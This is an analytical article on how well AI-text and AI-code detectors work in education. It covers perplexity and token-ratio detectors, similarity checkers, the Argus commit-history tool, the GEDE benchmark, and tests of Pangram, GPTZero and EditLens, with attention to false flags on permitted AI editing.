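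*Detecting AI-Generated Code Assignments Using Perplexity of Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2024) adapts perplexity to student assignments. The method hides parts of a program, especially those with the highest perplexity, and uses a second model to fill them in. It then ranks the original against these variants by a score that combines overall perplexity with how much perplexity varies from line to line. AI code should rank high, because it already has low perplexity and the changes have little effect on it. The method's average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.56 for GPTZero, but the only generator tested was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT.

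Instead of using token probabilities, Ye and colleagues asked a language model to explain a program and then rewrite it. They assumed that a model changes AI-written code less than human code. With eight rewrites of each program, the average similarity between the original and the rewrites gave an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82 on two sets of Python problems. The best method based on token probabilities reached 0.67 on one set and 0.63 on the other. The AI programs came from GPT-4 and three older or smaller models, so these results are also out of date.

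### Comparing a model tuned on AI code with one tuned on human code

In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on code from current models. They started with human files from public code repositories. GPT-5.6 summarised each file as a specification, and Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 or GLM-5.2 wrote a new file from the specification alone. For other parts of the test, the researchers used four models that had played no part in training the detectors, or had a model alter or extend a human file. The test contained 2,541 human files and 11,773 AI-involved files, in which a model had written or substantially changed at least part of the code.

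The table gives averages over six kinds of AI involvement.

| Method | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Six likelihood statistics | 0.475–0.518 | 0.3–0.9% |
| Six trained baselines | 0.723–0.817 | 13.4–36.1% |
| The researchers' token ratio | 0.838 | 47.1% |
| Token ratio with scores for blocks of lines | 0.852–0.853 | 48.4% |

Log-rank, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which are likelihood statistics, all worked on prose in earlier tests, but on code they flagged AI-involved files no more often than human ones. For files that a model wrote from a specification, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was below 0.4, meaning it tended to score AI code as more human-like than human code. This is possibly because the scoring model had already learned from public repositories, which would make human code from them unusually predictable. Reversing the scores did not produce a usable detector.

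Xu and Sheng's method was one of the six, and its average AUROC was 0.475, far below the 0.87 reported in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Xu and colleagues had to reconstruct the method and tested it on repository files instead of assignments. The 2024 paper leaves out one of the formulas and the weights for combining the parts of the score.

Their own method starts with two copies of a small language model for code. One copy gets extra training on 6,001 AI files and the other on 6,001 human files. For each token, the detector calculates

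s = log p_AI − log p_human,

where p_AI and p_human are the probabilities that the two copies give to that token. If the AI-tuned copy gives the name `total` a probability of 0.4 and the human-tuned copy gives it 0.3, s is 0.29. If both give a colon a probability of 0.99, s is 0. Forced tokens therefore add nothing either way, and an odd subject that makes a name improbable to both copies largely cancels out. The file's score is the average of s over all its tokens.

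The method depends on comparing the two copies. When the researchers used only the AI-tuned copy's probabilities, the TPR fell from 47.1% to 0.5%. Even with both copies, each token provides very little evidence. The researchers set one threshold at 0.0116, using a separate group of human files. At that threshold, the AI-tuned copy assigns a typical token a probability only about 1.2% higher than the human-tuned copy does. Over a file of about 80 lines, the average length of the human test files, these small differences can add up to usable evidence, but in a ten-line exercise, chance variation could easily hide them.

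Much of the detector's evidence came from comments, the notes programmers write for human readers. Ignoring comments reduced the TPR from 47.1% to 21.4%, and scoring only the code tokens reduced it to 6.4%. A student who deletes a chatbot's comments would therefore remove much of what this detector relies on.

Layout mattered less, since the AUROC fell only from 0.838 to 0.802 when the researchers stripped out indentation, blank lines and extra spaces. Running code through a formatter would therefore leave most of the signal this detector uses.

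### When a model wrote only part of the file

The TPR differs greatly between whole AI files and mixed ones, which the average of 48% doesn't show. The next table compares three detectors at an FPR of 1%: the token ratio, a version of it that also scores blocks of eight lines, and DroidDetect, the best trained baseline at this FPR.

| What the model did | DroidDetect TPR | Token ratio TPR | With eight-line blocks TPR |
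|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the file from a specification | 67.6% | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| The same, with models new to the detector | 64.0% | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| Saw a human file and wrote its own version | 57.2% | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| Completed a file that a person began | 5.2% | 12.0% | 25.5% |
| Refactored a human file | 20.2% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| Filled gaps in a human file | 2.5% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. In this test, it produced many scattered AI passages with a median length of two lines.

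Files that mix human and AI code are harder to judge. Averaging over the whole file dilutes the signal from a short AI passage. The passage is also less distinctive, because a model that completes or repairs a file tends to copy the names and layout already there.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of dilution on files that a model had completed or filled in. When they gave the detector the exact location of the AI passages and compared those passages with the same lines of the human originals, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.76. In files whose AI passages had a median length of four lines or fewer, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, so the detector could hardly distinguish such short passages from human code even when given their location.

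The block version divides the file into groups of eight lines, estimates whether a model was involved in writing each group, and combines the estimates. It helps most when AI wrote nearly everything. It caught 48% of mixed files with at least 80% AI lines, while the token ratio caught 27%. Both caught about 11% of mixed files with less than 20% AI lines.

A student who has a chatbot fill a few gaps is therefore unlikely to be caught. If a fifth of submissions contain such code, about 74% of the submissions flagged by the block version will contain it, but an unflagged submission will still have an 18% chance of containing it, down only slightly from 20% before the check.

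Highlighting individual lines produces more false positives than judging whole files. With the threshold chosen for lines, the method wrongly marked 17% of the lines in human-written files. The average file in that test had about 100 lines, so a teacher could see about 17 lines highlighted in an honest programmer's work. The FPR for whole files was below 1%, because combining many lines evens out such errors. Xu and colleagues warn against showing highlights without calibrating them separately.

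The detector's performance also depends heavily on the kind of examples it was trained on. On DroidCollection, another public set of human and AI code, the researchers' best version caught 14.5% of AI-involved files at an FPR of 1%. After they retrained it on examples from DroidCollection, it caught 94.0%. This difference is much larger than the difference in detection rates between models that were in its original training data and models that weren't, so a detector may work on code from a new chatbot but still fail on a new kind of assignment.

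### False flags in different programming languages

To check for false flags, Xu and colleagues ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. They kept the thresholds that had flagged 1% of a separate set of human files. The overall false positive rate was between 0.55% and 0.81%, depending on the version, but it varied widely between languages.

| Language | Files | Token ratio FPR | With 16-line blocks FPR |
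|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3,038 | 0.33% | 0.13% |
| Java | 3,173 | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| JavaScript | 4,545 | 0.86% | 0.68% |
| C | 1,721 | 0.41% | 2.21% |
| PHP | 1,125 | 1.42% | 0.00% |
| Objective-C | 213 | 1.88% | 0.94% |
| Dart | 255 | 0.00% | 4.31% |
| All files | 19,445 | 0.60% | 0.55% |

With 16-line blocks, the false positive rate for Dart, a language used mainly for mobile apps, was nearly eight times the overall rate. If the detector catches the same share of AI code in every language, a flag on a Dart program is only about an eighth as strong as evidence of AI use as a flag is overall. The Dart rate is imprecise because it comes from 11 wrongly flagged files, compared with about 38 for C.

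The two versions of the detector had trouble with different programming languages, so a teacher can't simply treat some languages as risky. The token-ratio version wrongly flagged no Dart files but a high proportion of PHP files, none of which the 16-line version wrongly flagged. The false positive rate has to be measured for the exact version and language that a course uses.

A code detector also has to be tested on student work. Xu and colleagues took their files from public repositories, and a class solving the same exercise may produce far more uniform code. They call their detection figures an upper bound, partly because they used few models and prompts to make the mixed files.

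### Checking programs for similarity

Programming teachers used software to compare submissions long before ChatGPT. MOSS and JPlag, two widely used similarity checkers, look for shared structure between programs, so renaming a few variables doesn't hide copying. When they find a match, the teacher can compare the two programs, but a chatbot's answer has no public original to compare it with.

Similarity checkers can still detect AI code if several students use the same model. *Same Same But Different* (2025) found that programs from GPT-4 resembled one another more than human programs did. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that checkers can give suspiciously high similarity values to programs generated by the same model.

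Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023), in *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, tested how far detection depends on the number of AI users. They ran MOSS and JPlag on sets of 100 solutions to questions from two introductory Java courses. They counted a solution as AI-written if its closest match was a ChatGPT solution and the similarity was above a fixed limit. Detection was weak when ChatGPT had written 5% of the solutions and much better when it had written 50%, because more AI solutions meant more chances of a close match.

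In this test, the researchers knew which solutions came from ChatGPT, so they could tell what a match meant. A teacher doesn't know where each solution came from. Two similar programs in a real class might come from the same chatbot, from one student copying another, or from two students who both wrote the standard answer.

*Same Same But Different* suggests adding known AI-written programs to the comparison. On a small exercise such as the ten-line function, however, an honest student's code could match an AI sample almost perfectly and be falsely flagged. Longer and more open assignments make a chance match less likely, but Wang and colleagues note that AI solutions to complex questions also vary more, which makes them harder to find.

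*The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes a course that dealt with automatic code generators partly through its rules. Its syllabus counts it as a violation if a submission is flagged as similar to others because the student used such a generator. Applying the rule requires knowing why the submissions are similar, which the similarity score cannot establish.

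### Features that the course has not taught

Teachers often notice AI code because it uses something the class hasn't learned. *Emails for SIGCSE list about CS and poor use of ChatGPT* (Vahid, 2023) gives the example of `while(true)` loops, which run until a `break` command stops them. For *ChatGPT and Cheat Detection in CS1 Using a Program Autograding System*, Vahid, Areizaga and Pang (2023) had ChatGPT complete 10 assignments as if it were 20 different students, and found that its programs tended to depart from the taught style. They used a checking tool from zyBooks, a company where Vahid also works.

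Such departures, known as style anomalies, are only a partial guide. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, cite a 2024 study by Denzler, Vahid and Pang in which 44% of ChatGPT's programs triggered style checks. In the latest run of the course that Denzler and colleagues studied, 26% of submissions had many anomalies, but neither figure is a false-positive rate.

Human judges who use these clues make many mistakes. Wang and colleagues showed instructors and teaching assistants 32 solutions, 14 of them by ChatGPT, and received 10 sets of answers. Their clues included methods not yet taught, inconsistent formatting and spelling errors. On average, the judges caught 69% of the AI solutions and wrongly flagged 22% of the student solutions. At these rates, if a fifth of submissions were AI-written, fewer than half of the flagged submissions would be AI-written. Individual judges' F1 scores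 ranged from 40% to 100%.

Students can also avoid this signal. An instructor in *To Police or to Guide* (2026), an interview study, found that looking for features the course had not taught was an effective way to spot possible AI use. But the study points out that this misses students who remove the forbidden code, which is easier if they know the policy. A student can instead tell a chatbot to use only what the first four weeks of the course covered.

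Students who already knew how to program are most at risk of a false flag. Suppose a language feature the course hasn't taught appears in 30% of AI submissions and 3% of honest ones. For a typical student, finding it multiplies the odds of AI use by 10. But a student who learned the language at a summer job might use the feature in 30% of their own programs, in which case finding it should not change the odds.

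Comparing a program with the student's earlier work can help. In the competitive programming course, staff noticed submissions that did not match the student's earlier style, and when confronted, many students admitted using ChatGPT or a similar tool. The comparison is less useful in the first weeks, when there is little earlier work, or if the student used a chatbot from the start. A change in style can also mean that the student has learned something new.

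### Argus and the history of a program

Argus, a tool that Racovan and colleagues built at Purdue University, uses both a program's style and a record of how the program developed. They used it in an introductory C course with 13 assignments a term. Students work on a university server, which saves a copy of their program, called a commit, each time they compile and test it. Teachers can look at these copies as well as the final version. Students are told that the copies are saved.

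Argus gives each student an H-score from several kinds of evidence:

- It looks for advanced C features and stylistic patterns that don't fit the course. One example is the `inline` keyword, which professional programmers use to make code run faster but which serves no purpose in these assignments. It also looks for comments that mention a language model by name.
- It compares the time between the first commit and the final submission with the time that an assignment of that size should take.
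- It looks for bursts, which are commits that add at least 30 new lines at a rate of 15 or more lines a minute. Such a burst suggests pasting.

The developers weighted the style features by running current models on old assignments and seeing which features appeared. Argus then adjusts the weights to the class. If most students need a feature for an assignment, it counts for little or nothing, while a rare feature counts for more. This prevents many false flags, but it can raise the score of the one student who learned C elsewhere. And as more students use AI, the features common in AI code become less rare in the class and count for less.

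A commit history can show things that the finished file does not. For instance, an H-score may rise during the assignment and then drop sharply just before the deadline, which Racovan and colleagues say usually means that the student is removing suspicious code. But a burst of new lines shows only that they were added quickly. It can come from a student pasting in code they wrote in another editor, and a student can avoid it by slowly retyping a chatbot's answer.

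Racovan and colleagues ran Argus on 42,695 submissions from six spring terms with the same instructor and similar assignments. The table gives the average H-score and the correlation between H-scores and exam marks. A correlation of −1 would mean that marks fall in an exact straight line as scores rise, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Spring term | Average H-score | Correlation with exam marks |
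|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | Near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | Near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

The near-zero averages before ChatGPT are good evidence that Argus rarely gives honest students high scores, but they don't show that it never does. An average over hundreds of students can stay close to zero even if a few score very high, and the highest scores in the terms before 2026 were around 40 to 45.

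In spring 2026, three members of staff reviewed the 300 students with the highest H-scores, plus any student among the top 150 for a single assignment. They worked independently and then met to agree on each case, giving students the benefit of the doubt. Each reviewer spent about eight hours, with a median of 1.5 minutes per student. Reviewing one student's history without the tool took more than 10 minutes. They flagged 267 of the 584 students who had completed the first midterm exam, or 45.7%. By comparison, in an anonymous survey of students on an online master's course, 28% of the 49 respondents admitted generating code with AI when it was not allowed (Delphino, 2025, *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*).

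The reviewers found too little evidence to pursue four of the 150 students with the highest H-scores. Some of these four students' bursts were text they had copied from the assignment description. In other cases, the student had used untaught features coherently throughout, as someone with earlier programming experience would. Staff who looked only at the final file or the H-score could have accused these four students.

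The four cases can't be treated as a 2.7% false-positive rate for Argus, because that rate has to be measured on students known to have worked without AI, and nobody knows for certain who wrote the other 146 students' code. Staff also didn't review the pre-ChatGPT submissions by hand, so the study doesn't show how often reviewers would wrongly flag an honest student. A university could measure this by mixing some old submissions in with the new ones without telling the reviewers which are which.

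### What exam marks can confirm

The exams independently check the flags, because students sat them on paper, under supervision and without notes. In 2026, flagged students averaged 61.9% and the others 73.5%. Marks also fell as the number of flagged assignments rose, from an average of 69.4% for students with one to 54.4% for those with eight or more. If the reviewers had flagged students at random, the two groups should have had similar marks.

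The change over time also supports the finding about the group. If H-scores only picked out weak programmers, they should have been linked to low marks before students had chatbots, and they were not. This evidence is limited because nearly everyone had an H-score close to zero in those years, which leaves little variation to compare with the marks. The later link also doesn't show that AI use caused the low marks, because students who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask a chatbot for help.

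Exam marks are much weaker evidence about one student. A correlation of −0.54 means that H-scores account for only about 29% of the variation in marks. If marks in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 points, a randomly chosen flagged student would do better than a randomly chosen unflagged student about one time in three. A mark of 60% would multiply the odds that a student belongs to the flagged group by only 1.3.

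A low mark may also come from illness, nerves or weak preparation, and a strong programmer can use a chatbot to save time and still do well in the exam. The marks are least helpful for students with a single flagged assignment, who averaged only four points less than the unflagged students.

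## Judging work written partly by a student and partly by a model

Two students hand in essays on the same question. Ana worked out an argument, wrote 800 words and asked a chatbot to improve her English. Ben pasted the question into the chatbot and submitted its answer. Many universities allow what Ana did and forbid what Ben did. But the chatbot produced some of the wording in both essays, and a detector can only measure the traces this leaves, so it can't show who supplied the ideas.

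A detector with two labels has to call Ana's essay either human or AI. If it counts edited writing as AI, it flags her along with Ben. Counting edited writing as human requires a threshold high enough to clear her essay, which will also let some generated essays pass. Students like Ana are probably common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two thirds of the messages about writing asked the chatbot to work on the user's own text.

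### Spliced text and polished text

A student and a model can share the writing in two ways. In a spliced text, each passage has one author. A student might write the introduction and have a chatbot write the next paragraph, leaving a boundary that a detector could in principle find. In a text that a model has polished throughout, every sentence may combine the student's idea with the model's wording, so it makes no sense to ask which of them wrote a particular sentence. Thai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that replaces every word of a paragraph with a synonym. By word count, the paragraph would be 100% AI, although the student supplied all the ideas.

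People who write with a model often mix its wording closely with their own. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had 99 people write in an editor that recorded every change. The writers could ask a model to continue the text or revise a passage, and accept or reject the result. The 362 usable texts averaged about 460 words and 23 switches between human and AI wording, or roughly one every 20 words. An older test collection, made by joining human and AI passages, averaged fewer than three switches per text. A detector that finds the joins in such a collection may do much worse on an essay that a student wrote with a chatbot open.

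### Moving the line between permitted and forbidden help

Gehring and Paaßen tested how well detectors can enforce different rules. Their benchmark, GEDE, starts with 916 essays from before ChatGPT: 439 by students at British universities, 402 from an online essay forum and 75 by American school pupils. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, produced most of the more than 12,500 AI versions. Together the essays cover eight levels of student contribution:

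1. The student writes the essay alone.
2. A model makes small corrections to the student's essay.
3. A model rewrites the student's essay but keeps its content.
4. A model writes an essay from a summary of the student's essay.
5. A model does the same, but also sees the task description.
6. A model writes the essay from the task description alone.
7. Another model rewrites an AI essay.
8. A paraphrasing program rewrites an AI essay to hide its origin.

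A policy then sets a cutoff on this scale, with permitted work above it and forbidden work below. Gehring and Paaßen tried different cutoffs and measured how much forbidden work four detectors (DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT, Ghostbuster and their RoBERTa classifier) caught while flagging 5% of the permitted work.

| Most AI help that the policy allows | TPR at an FPR of 5%, across the four detectors |
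|---|---|
| None | 57–91% |
| Small corrections | 29–63% |
| Rewriting the student's own essay | 22–55% |
| Writing an essay from a summary | 9–13% |
| Writing an essay from a summary and the task | 7–11% |

A program that flagged essays at random would have a TPR of 5%, so the detectors did little better than chance under the two loosest policies. The RoBERTa classifier had the highest TPR under the strictest policy, 91%, but only 39% when the policy allowed rewriting. It was trained only on the two extremes of the scale and gave many edited essays high scores, which were useful under the strictest policy but misleading when rewriting was allowed.

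In another comparison, the forbidden essays were always those that a model wrote from the task description. RoBERTa caught 99.8% of these when the threshold was set to flag 5% of unaided essays, 52% when it was set to flag 5% of corrected essays, and 30% when it was set to flag 5% of rewritten ones. Detection fell because students' own essays, once edited, scored nearly as high as the generated ones, so the threshold had to rise.

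Even a 5% limit on false flags can be unfair to students who use permitted help. When the policy allows rewriting, about a fifth of the permitted essays in GEDE are unaided, two fifths are corrected and two fifths are rewritten. If all the false flags fell on the rewritten essays, 12.5% of those would be flagged, but the overall rate would still be 5%.

The "small corrections" also sometimes went beyond fixing errors. The instructions were to make minor improvements to grammar and language, but the message with the essay began "Rewrite this text". In one example, GPT-4o-mini replaced "is" with "entails" in a phrase about what innovation is, though nothing was wrong with the original. A student who asks for proofreading could get similar changes and accept them all without thinking of them as rewriting.

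The results varied with the generating model and the kind of essay. With rewriting allowed, Fast-DetectGPT caught 69% of forbidden work when GPT-4o-mini had produced all the AI versions and 75% when Llama had, but 55% when the test combined them. A school can't choose which chatbots its students use, so the combined figure is more realistic. The same detector caught 67% of forbidden work among the British university essays and 31% among the American school essays.

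Gehring and Paaßen also shortened the essays, which were about 300 words long, to at most 250, 200, 150, 100 or 50 words, cutting at the end of a sentence. All four detectors did worse as the essays got shorter. Ghostbuster declined the most, with a considerable drop below 250 words. RoBERTa declined the least and did best on the shortest texts, but still performed poorly on them. A short answer that a chatbot has edited therefore contains little evidence, and that evidence doesn't show whether the student broke the rule.

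GEDE does not test any current commercial detector, and both of its generating models are old. Its summaries were also produced by a program, and a student's own notes might influence the finished essay more. Gehring and Paaßen deliberately did not train detectors on all the levels, but they recommend doing so. Their results show how poorly a detector built for two classes can suit a policy that allows some AI help, though a detector trained on edited text might do better.

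### Pangram and GPTZero on edited abstracts

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, an August 2026 study by Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, on edited text. The researchers collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash made three new versions of each: one refined from the original abstract alone, one refined from the abstract and the article, and one written from the article alone. The table gives the share of abstracts each detector flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

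| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Refined with the article | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The 2013–2015 originals predate ChatGPT and drew no flags, so the editing caused the flags on their refined versions. Pangram was very good at telling these originals from the versions refined from the abstract alone, with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for GPTZero. But a teacher who allows editing needs to tell refined abstracts from new ones written by a model, and Pangram flagged most of both.

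Changing the threshold slightly would not have solved this. With the threshold raised from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram still flagged 80% of the refined versions of the recent abstracts, down from 85%.

How far these figures apply to a student like Ana depends on how much editing she asked for. The "refine" instruction told Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Karr and colleagues warn that the flag rates on refined abstracts are not false-positive rates for unaided writing. They still conclude that detectors penalize "acceptable" AI-assisted editing, but that conclusion holds only where the rules accept this much rewriting. The study did not measure how often the products flag text in which a model has corrected only spelling and commas.

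The texts were also professional abstracts, averaging about 180 words across all versions, not student essays. Only one model did the rewriting. The researchers also asked a small chatbot model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge the texts, and it flagged 47% of the 2013–2015 originals. A teacher who asks a chatbot to judge student work could therefore do much worse than one who uses either commercial product.

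### Differences between disciplines

Flag rates on the recent abstracts varied widely by subject.

| Field, 2023–25 | Originals flagged, Pangram | Originals flagged, GPTZero | Refined from the abstract alone, Pangram | Refined from the abstract alone, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% | 69.9% | 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
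| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% | 92.4% | 58.2% |

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 152 original political science and theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which makes a false-positive rate above about 2% unlikely. These older abstracts therefore don't support the claim that detectors mistake humanities prose for AI writing. Researchers in these fields may have used AI more in the later period. The detectors may also be more sensitive to AI editing in these fields, since the same instruction to Gemini led to more flags in theology than in chemistry. If the same is true of student essays, a theology student who uses permitted AI editing is more likely to be flagged than a chemistry student who does the same.

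Scores also tended to be higher for abstracts with more words of at least ten letters and more words from a standard list of academic vocabulary, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.35. The calculation combined originals with AI rewrites, and Gemini may have added the long words, so the correlations are not evidence that long words get honest writers flagged.

### After a humaniser

Karr and colleagues then put every version through Undetectable AI, a commercial humaniser. Depending on the period, the share of AI versions that Pangram missed rose from 14–19% to 97–98%, and the share that GPTZero missed rose from 38–44% to 96%. Pangram flagged 80% of recent abstracts that a model had refined, but only about 4% after they had also been through the humaniser.

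This result applies to one humaniser at one setting. Pangram did far better against the humaniser that Jabarian and Imas used. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanised abstracts kept their scientific meaning. The abstracts' average length rose from 180 words to 229, so the program did more than swap words, and a reader who knew the article might have noticed errors.

### A flag when most students use permitted editing

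Suppose a class of 1,000 has a rule that allows AI editing but forbids generated drafts. One hundred students submit generated work, and the other 900 write their own essays and have a model edit them. If Pangram's rates on the recent abstracts applied, it would flag 97 of the 100 generated essays and 720 of the 900 edited ones. Of the 817 flagged students, 97 (12%) broke the rule, compared with 10% of the whole class.

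The teacher therefore learns almost nothing about a breach from a flag, because Pangram's rates, 97% and 80%, are so close that a flag multiplies the odds by only 1.2. GPTZero's rates, 85% and 48.5%, would raise the chance to 16%. The absence of a flag is more useful here, since only three of the 183 students whom Pangram didn't flag (1.6%) submitted generated work.

The share of flagged students who broke the rule depends heavily on how many students use the permitted help. If only 300 of the 900 had their essays edited and Pangram flagged none of the unaided ones, 29% of the flagged students would have broken the rule. If the rule instead forbade all AI editing, all 817 flags in the original example would be correct, even though the detector and the essays were the same.

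### Estimating how much a model changed

Some products have added a label between human and AI. In the admissions essays, counting Pangram's "Mixed" label as AI use sharply increased false flags. A single middle label is also too broad, because it can apply both to an essay with a few rephrased sentences and to one that a model rewrote completely. Pangram 3.0 introduced separate labels for "lightly" and "moderately" AI-assisted text, which the company said would make policy decisions easier, EdTech Chronicle reported.

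The labels come from EditLens, which Thai and colleagues, most of whom work at Pangram, built in three steps:

1. Three models edited human texts that predate large language models, following instructions such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive". The researchers collected 303 such instructions and kept some back for testing. The models also wrote complete texts to match the human ones.
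2. A program measured how far each new text, y, had moved from its original, x:

   Δ(x, y) = 1 − similarity(x, y).

One way to measure similarity is to turn each whole text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. Another is to count how many phrases in the edited text closely match a phrase in the original. A language model learned to predict Δ from the edited text alone.

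The last step is necessary because a teacher has no original to compare. It also limits what the score can mean. Many different originals could have led to the same finished text, so the best possible prediction is an average over them:

f(y) = E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y].

Suppose students wrote 70% of a certain kind of paragraph unaided, with a Δ of 0, and a model heavily edited the other 30%, with a Δ of 0.6. The best prediction for each paragraph is the average, 0.18. Under the research scale described earlier, anything from 0.16 to 0.63 counts as AI-edited, so all of the paragraphs would get that label even though most were written without AI.

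To test whether Δ matches what people notice, three experienced readers compared pairs of edited texts and chose the one with more AI editing. Agreement among the readers and either measure was about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so Δ is a reasonable but inexact measure of visible editing.

In a test on all three classes, EditLens did much better than other detectors at recognising edited text. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

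| Detector | Human | AI-edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 90.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| GPTZero | 77.3 | 50.9 | 89.8 |
| Pangram, earlier two-class version | 76.4 | 43.2 | 89.0 |
| Binoculars | 54.7 | 37.4 | 58.4 |

EditLens had an advantage because the test texts came from the same process as its training texts. Its average F1 fell from 90.4 to 86.6 on emails, which it had not trained on, and to 85.0 on texts from a new model. At separating generated text from everything else, as a school that allows editing would want, EditLens was 96.4% accurate and the earlier Pangram 92.3%. These accuracy figures do not show how much generated work either detector would catch at a very low FPR.

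The scores also rise with the size of an edit, at least for some common requests. The researchers applied each of nine standard instructions from Grammarly, a writing assistant, to nearly 200 human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. The difference between these last two requests matters to a teacher, because a model can summarise a student's essay without adding ideas but usually has to add some to make it more detailed.

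A score in the middle of the scale also does not show who wrote the first draft. On average, one round of AI editing raised the score of a human text by 0.38, and editing by human experts lowered the score of an AI text by 0.33. A student who has a chatbot rework her own draft and a student who reworks a chatbot's draft can therefore get the same score, though many rules would treat them differently.

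Karr and colleagues' results suggest that the finer scale does not remove the problem. They tested Pangram 3.2, which already used the EditLens design, according to *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026). Their threshold of 0.5 turned its output back into two classes, so some of the flagged abstracts might only have been "AI-assisted" by Pangram's own labels. But at least a quarter of the 2013–2015 abstracts refined from the abstract alone scored 1.0, the top of the scale, so no threshold could have cleared them without also clearing every generated abstract.

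A newer version, Pangram 4, may do better. The *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) says it is better at distinguishing fine-grained edits and finding boundaries in mixed text. The report also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and a false-negative rate of 0.34%. Those two error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.996, so the three figures can't all describe the same set of texts. None of them measures how often Pangram 4 confuses an edited essay with a generated one.

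### Marking sentences and words

A detector could also mark the passages that a model wrote and leave the teacher to judge whether they matter. People struggle to find such passages unaided. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (2025) cites an experiment in which participants identified the exact point of change from human to AI text in only 23.4% of cases.

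Dycke and colleagues had a complete record of who wrote what, so they could test such marking against it. They also tested two rules that forbid only some AI sentences, which is closer to real policies. A separate language model applied these rules, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators. The table shows how GPTZero and Pangram did when the researchers counted any label other than "human" as a flag.

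| What the detector had to find | GPTZero F1 | GPTZero FPR | Pangram F1 | Pangram FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with at least half AI tokens | 0.91 | 11.5% | 0.93 | 15.5% |
| Sentences with at least half AI tokens | 0.87 | 18.1% | 0.85 | 33.5% |
| AI sentences that answer the task or contain a key idea | 0.45 | 50.0% | 0.44 | 56.1% |
| AI sentences from any request except polishing | 0.26 | 54.3% | 0.25 | 60.1% |

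GPTZero and Pangram both did well on whole documents. Their false positives there may include co-written texts in which the model supplied less than half of the tokens, so the rates for purely human texts could be lower. Both products wrongly marked individual sentences more often. At these rates, if an essay contains 20 sentences that a student mostly wrote, GPTZero would wrongly mark about four of them and Pangram about seven. GPTZero's rate is partly due to the researchers counting it as an error when GPTZero declined to judge a sentence.

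F1 scores fell sharply when the label depended on a sentence's content or the request behind it. Dycke and colleagues say this is because detectors use surface features of the text. That is surely part of the reason, but it can't explain a score as low as 0.25. An open detector that flagged nearly every sentence scored 0.57 on the request-based rule, and a detector that found all the AI sentences but ignored the requests would have scored at least as high. A drop is plausible, but the exact figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

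A detector's label for a sentence can also depend on the text around it. In trials with Pangram 4.1, *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* found that some sentences changed category when only their context changed. The same paper ran Pangram on a 2024 journal article that openly quotes passages by ChatGPT. Pangram classified the article as 93% human and placed some of the ChatGPT passages in segments that it labelled human with high confidence. The article also contained dialogue and references, so this one document can't establish an error rate. Still, a teacher who asks a student to explain a highlighted sentence may be asking about the wrong one.

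*MixDetect* (2026) scores individual words and then separates how much of a text a model edited from how heavily it edited those parts:

S = Q × M,

where S is the overall amount of editing, Q its scope and M its intensity. An S of 0.2 could mean that a model completely rewrote a fifth of the essay (Q = 0.2, M = 1) or lightly edited all of it (Q = 1, M = 0.2). A single score cannot distinguish a generated paragraph from light polishing throughout, but Q and M might. The overall scores ranked texts in nearly the same order as EditLens, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94. This shows that the two methods agree, which is not the same as showing that either is right about a student's essay.

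### The Dartmouth provost's articles

A case at Dartmouth College concerned the difference between wording and ideas. In *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (21 September 2026), the student newspaper The Dartmouth reported that it had run the provost's academic articles and opinion pieces from 2026 through Pangram and found a median "AI-written" share of 96%. The provost replied that he used AI for "making writing processes more efficient", but that it was not a "substitute" for his own "intellectual judgment or authorship".

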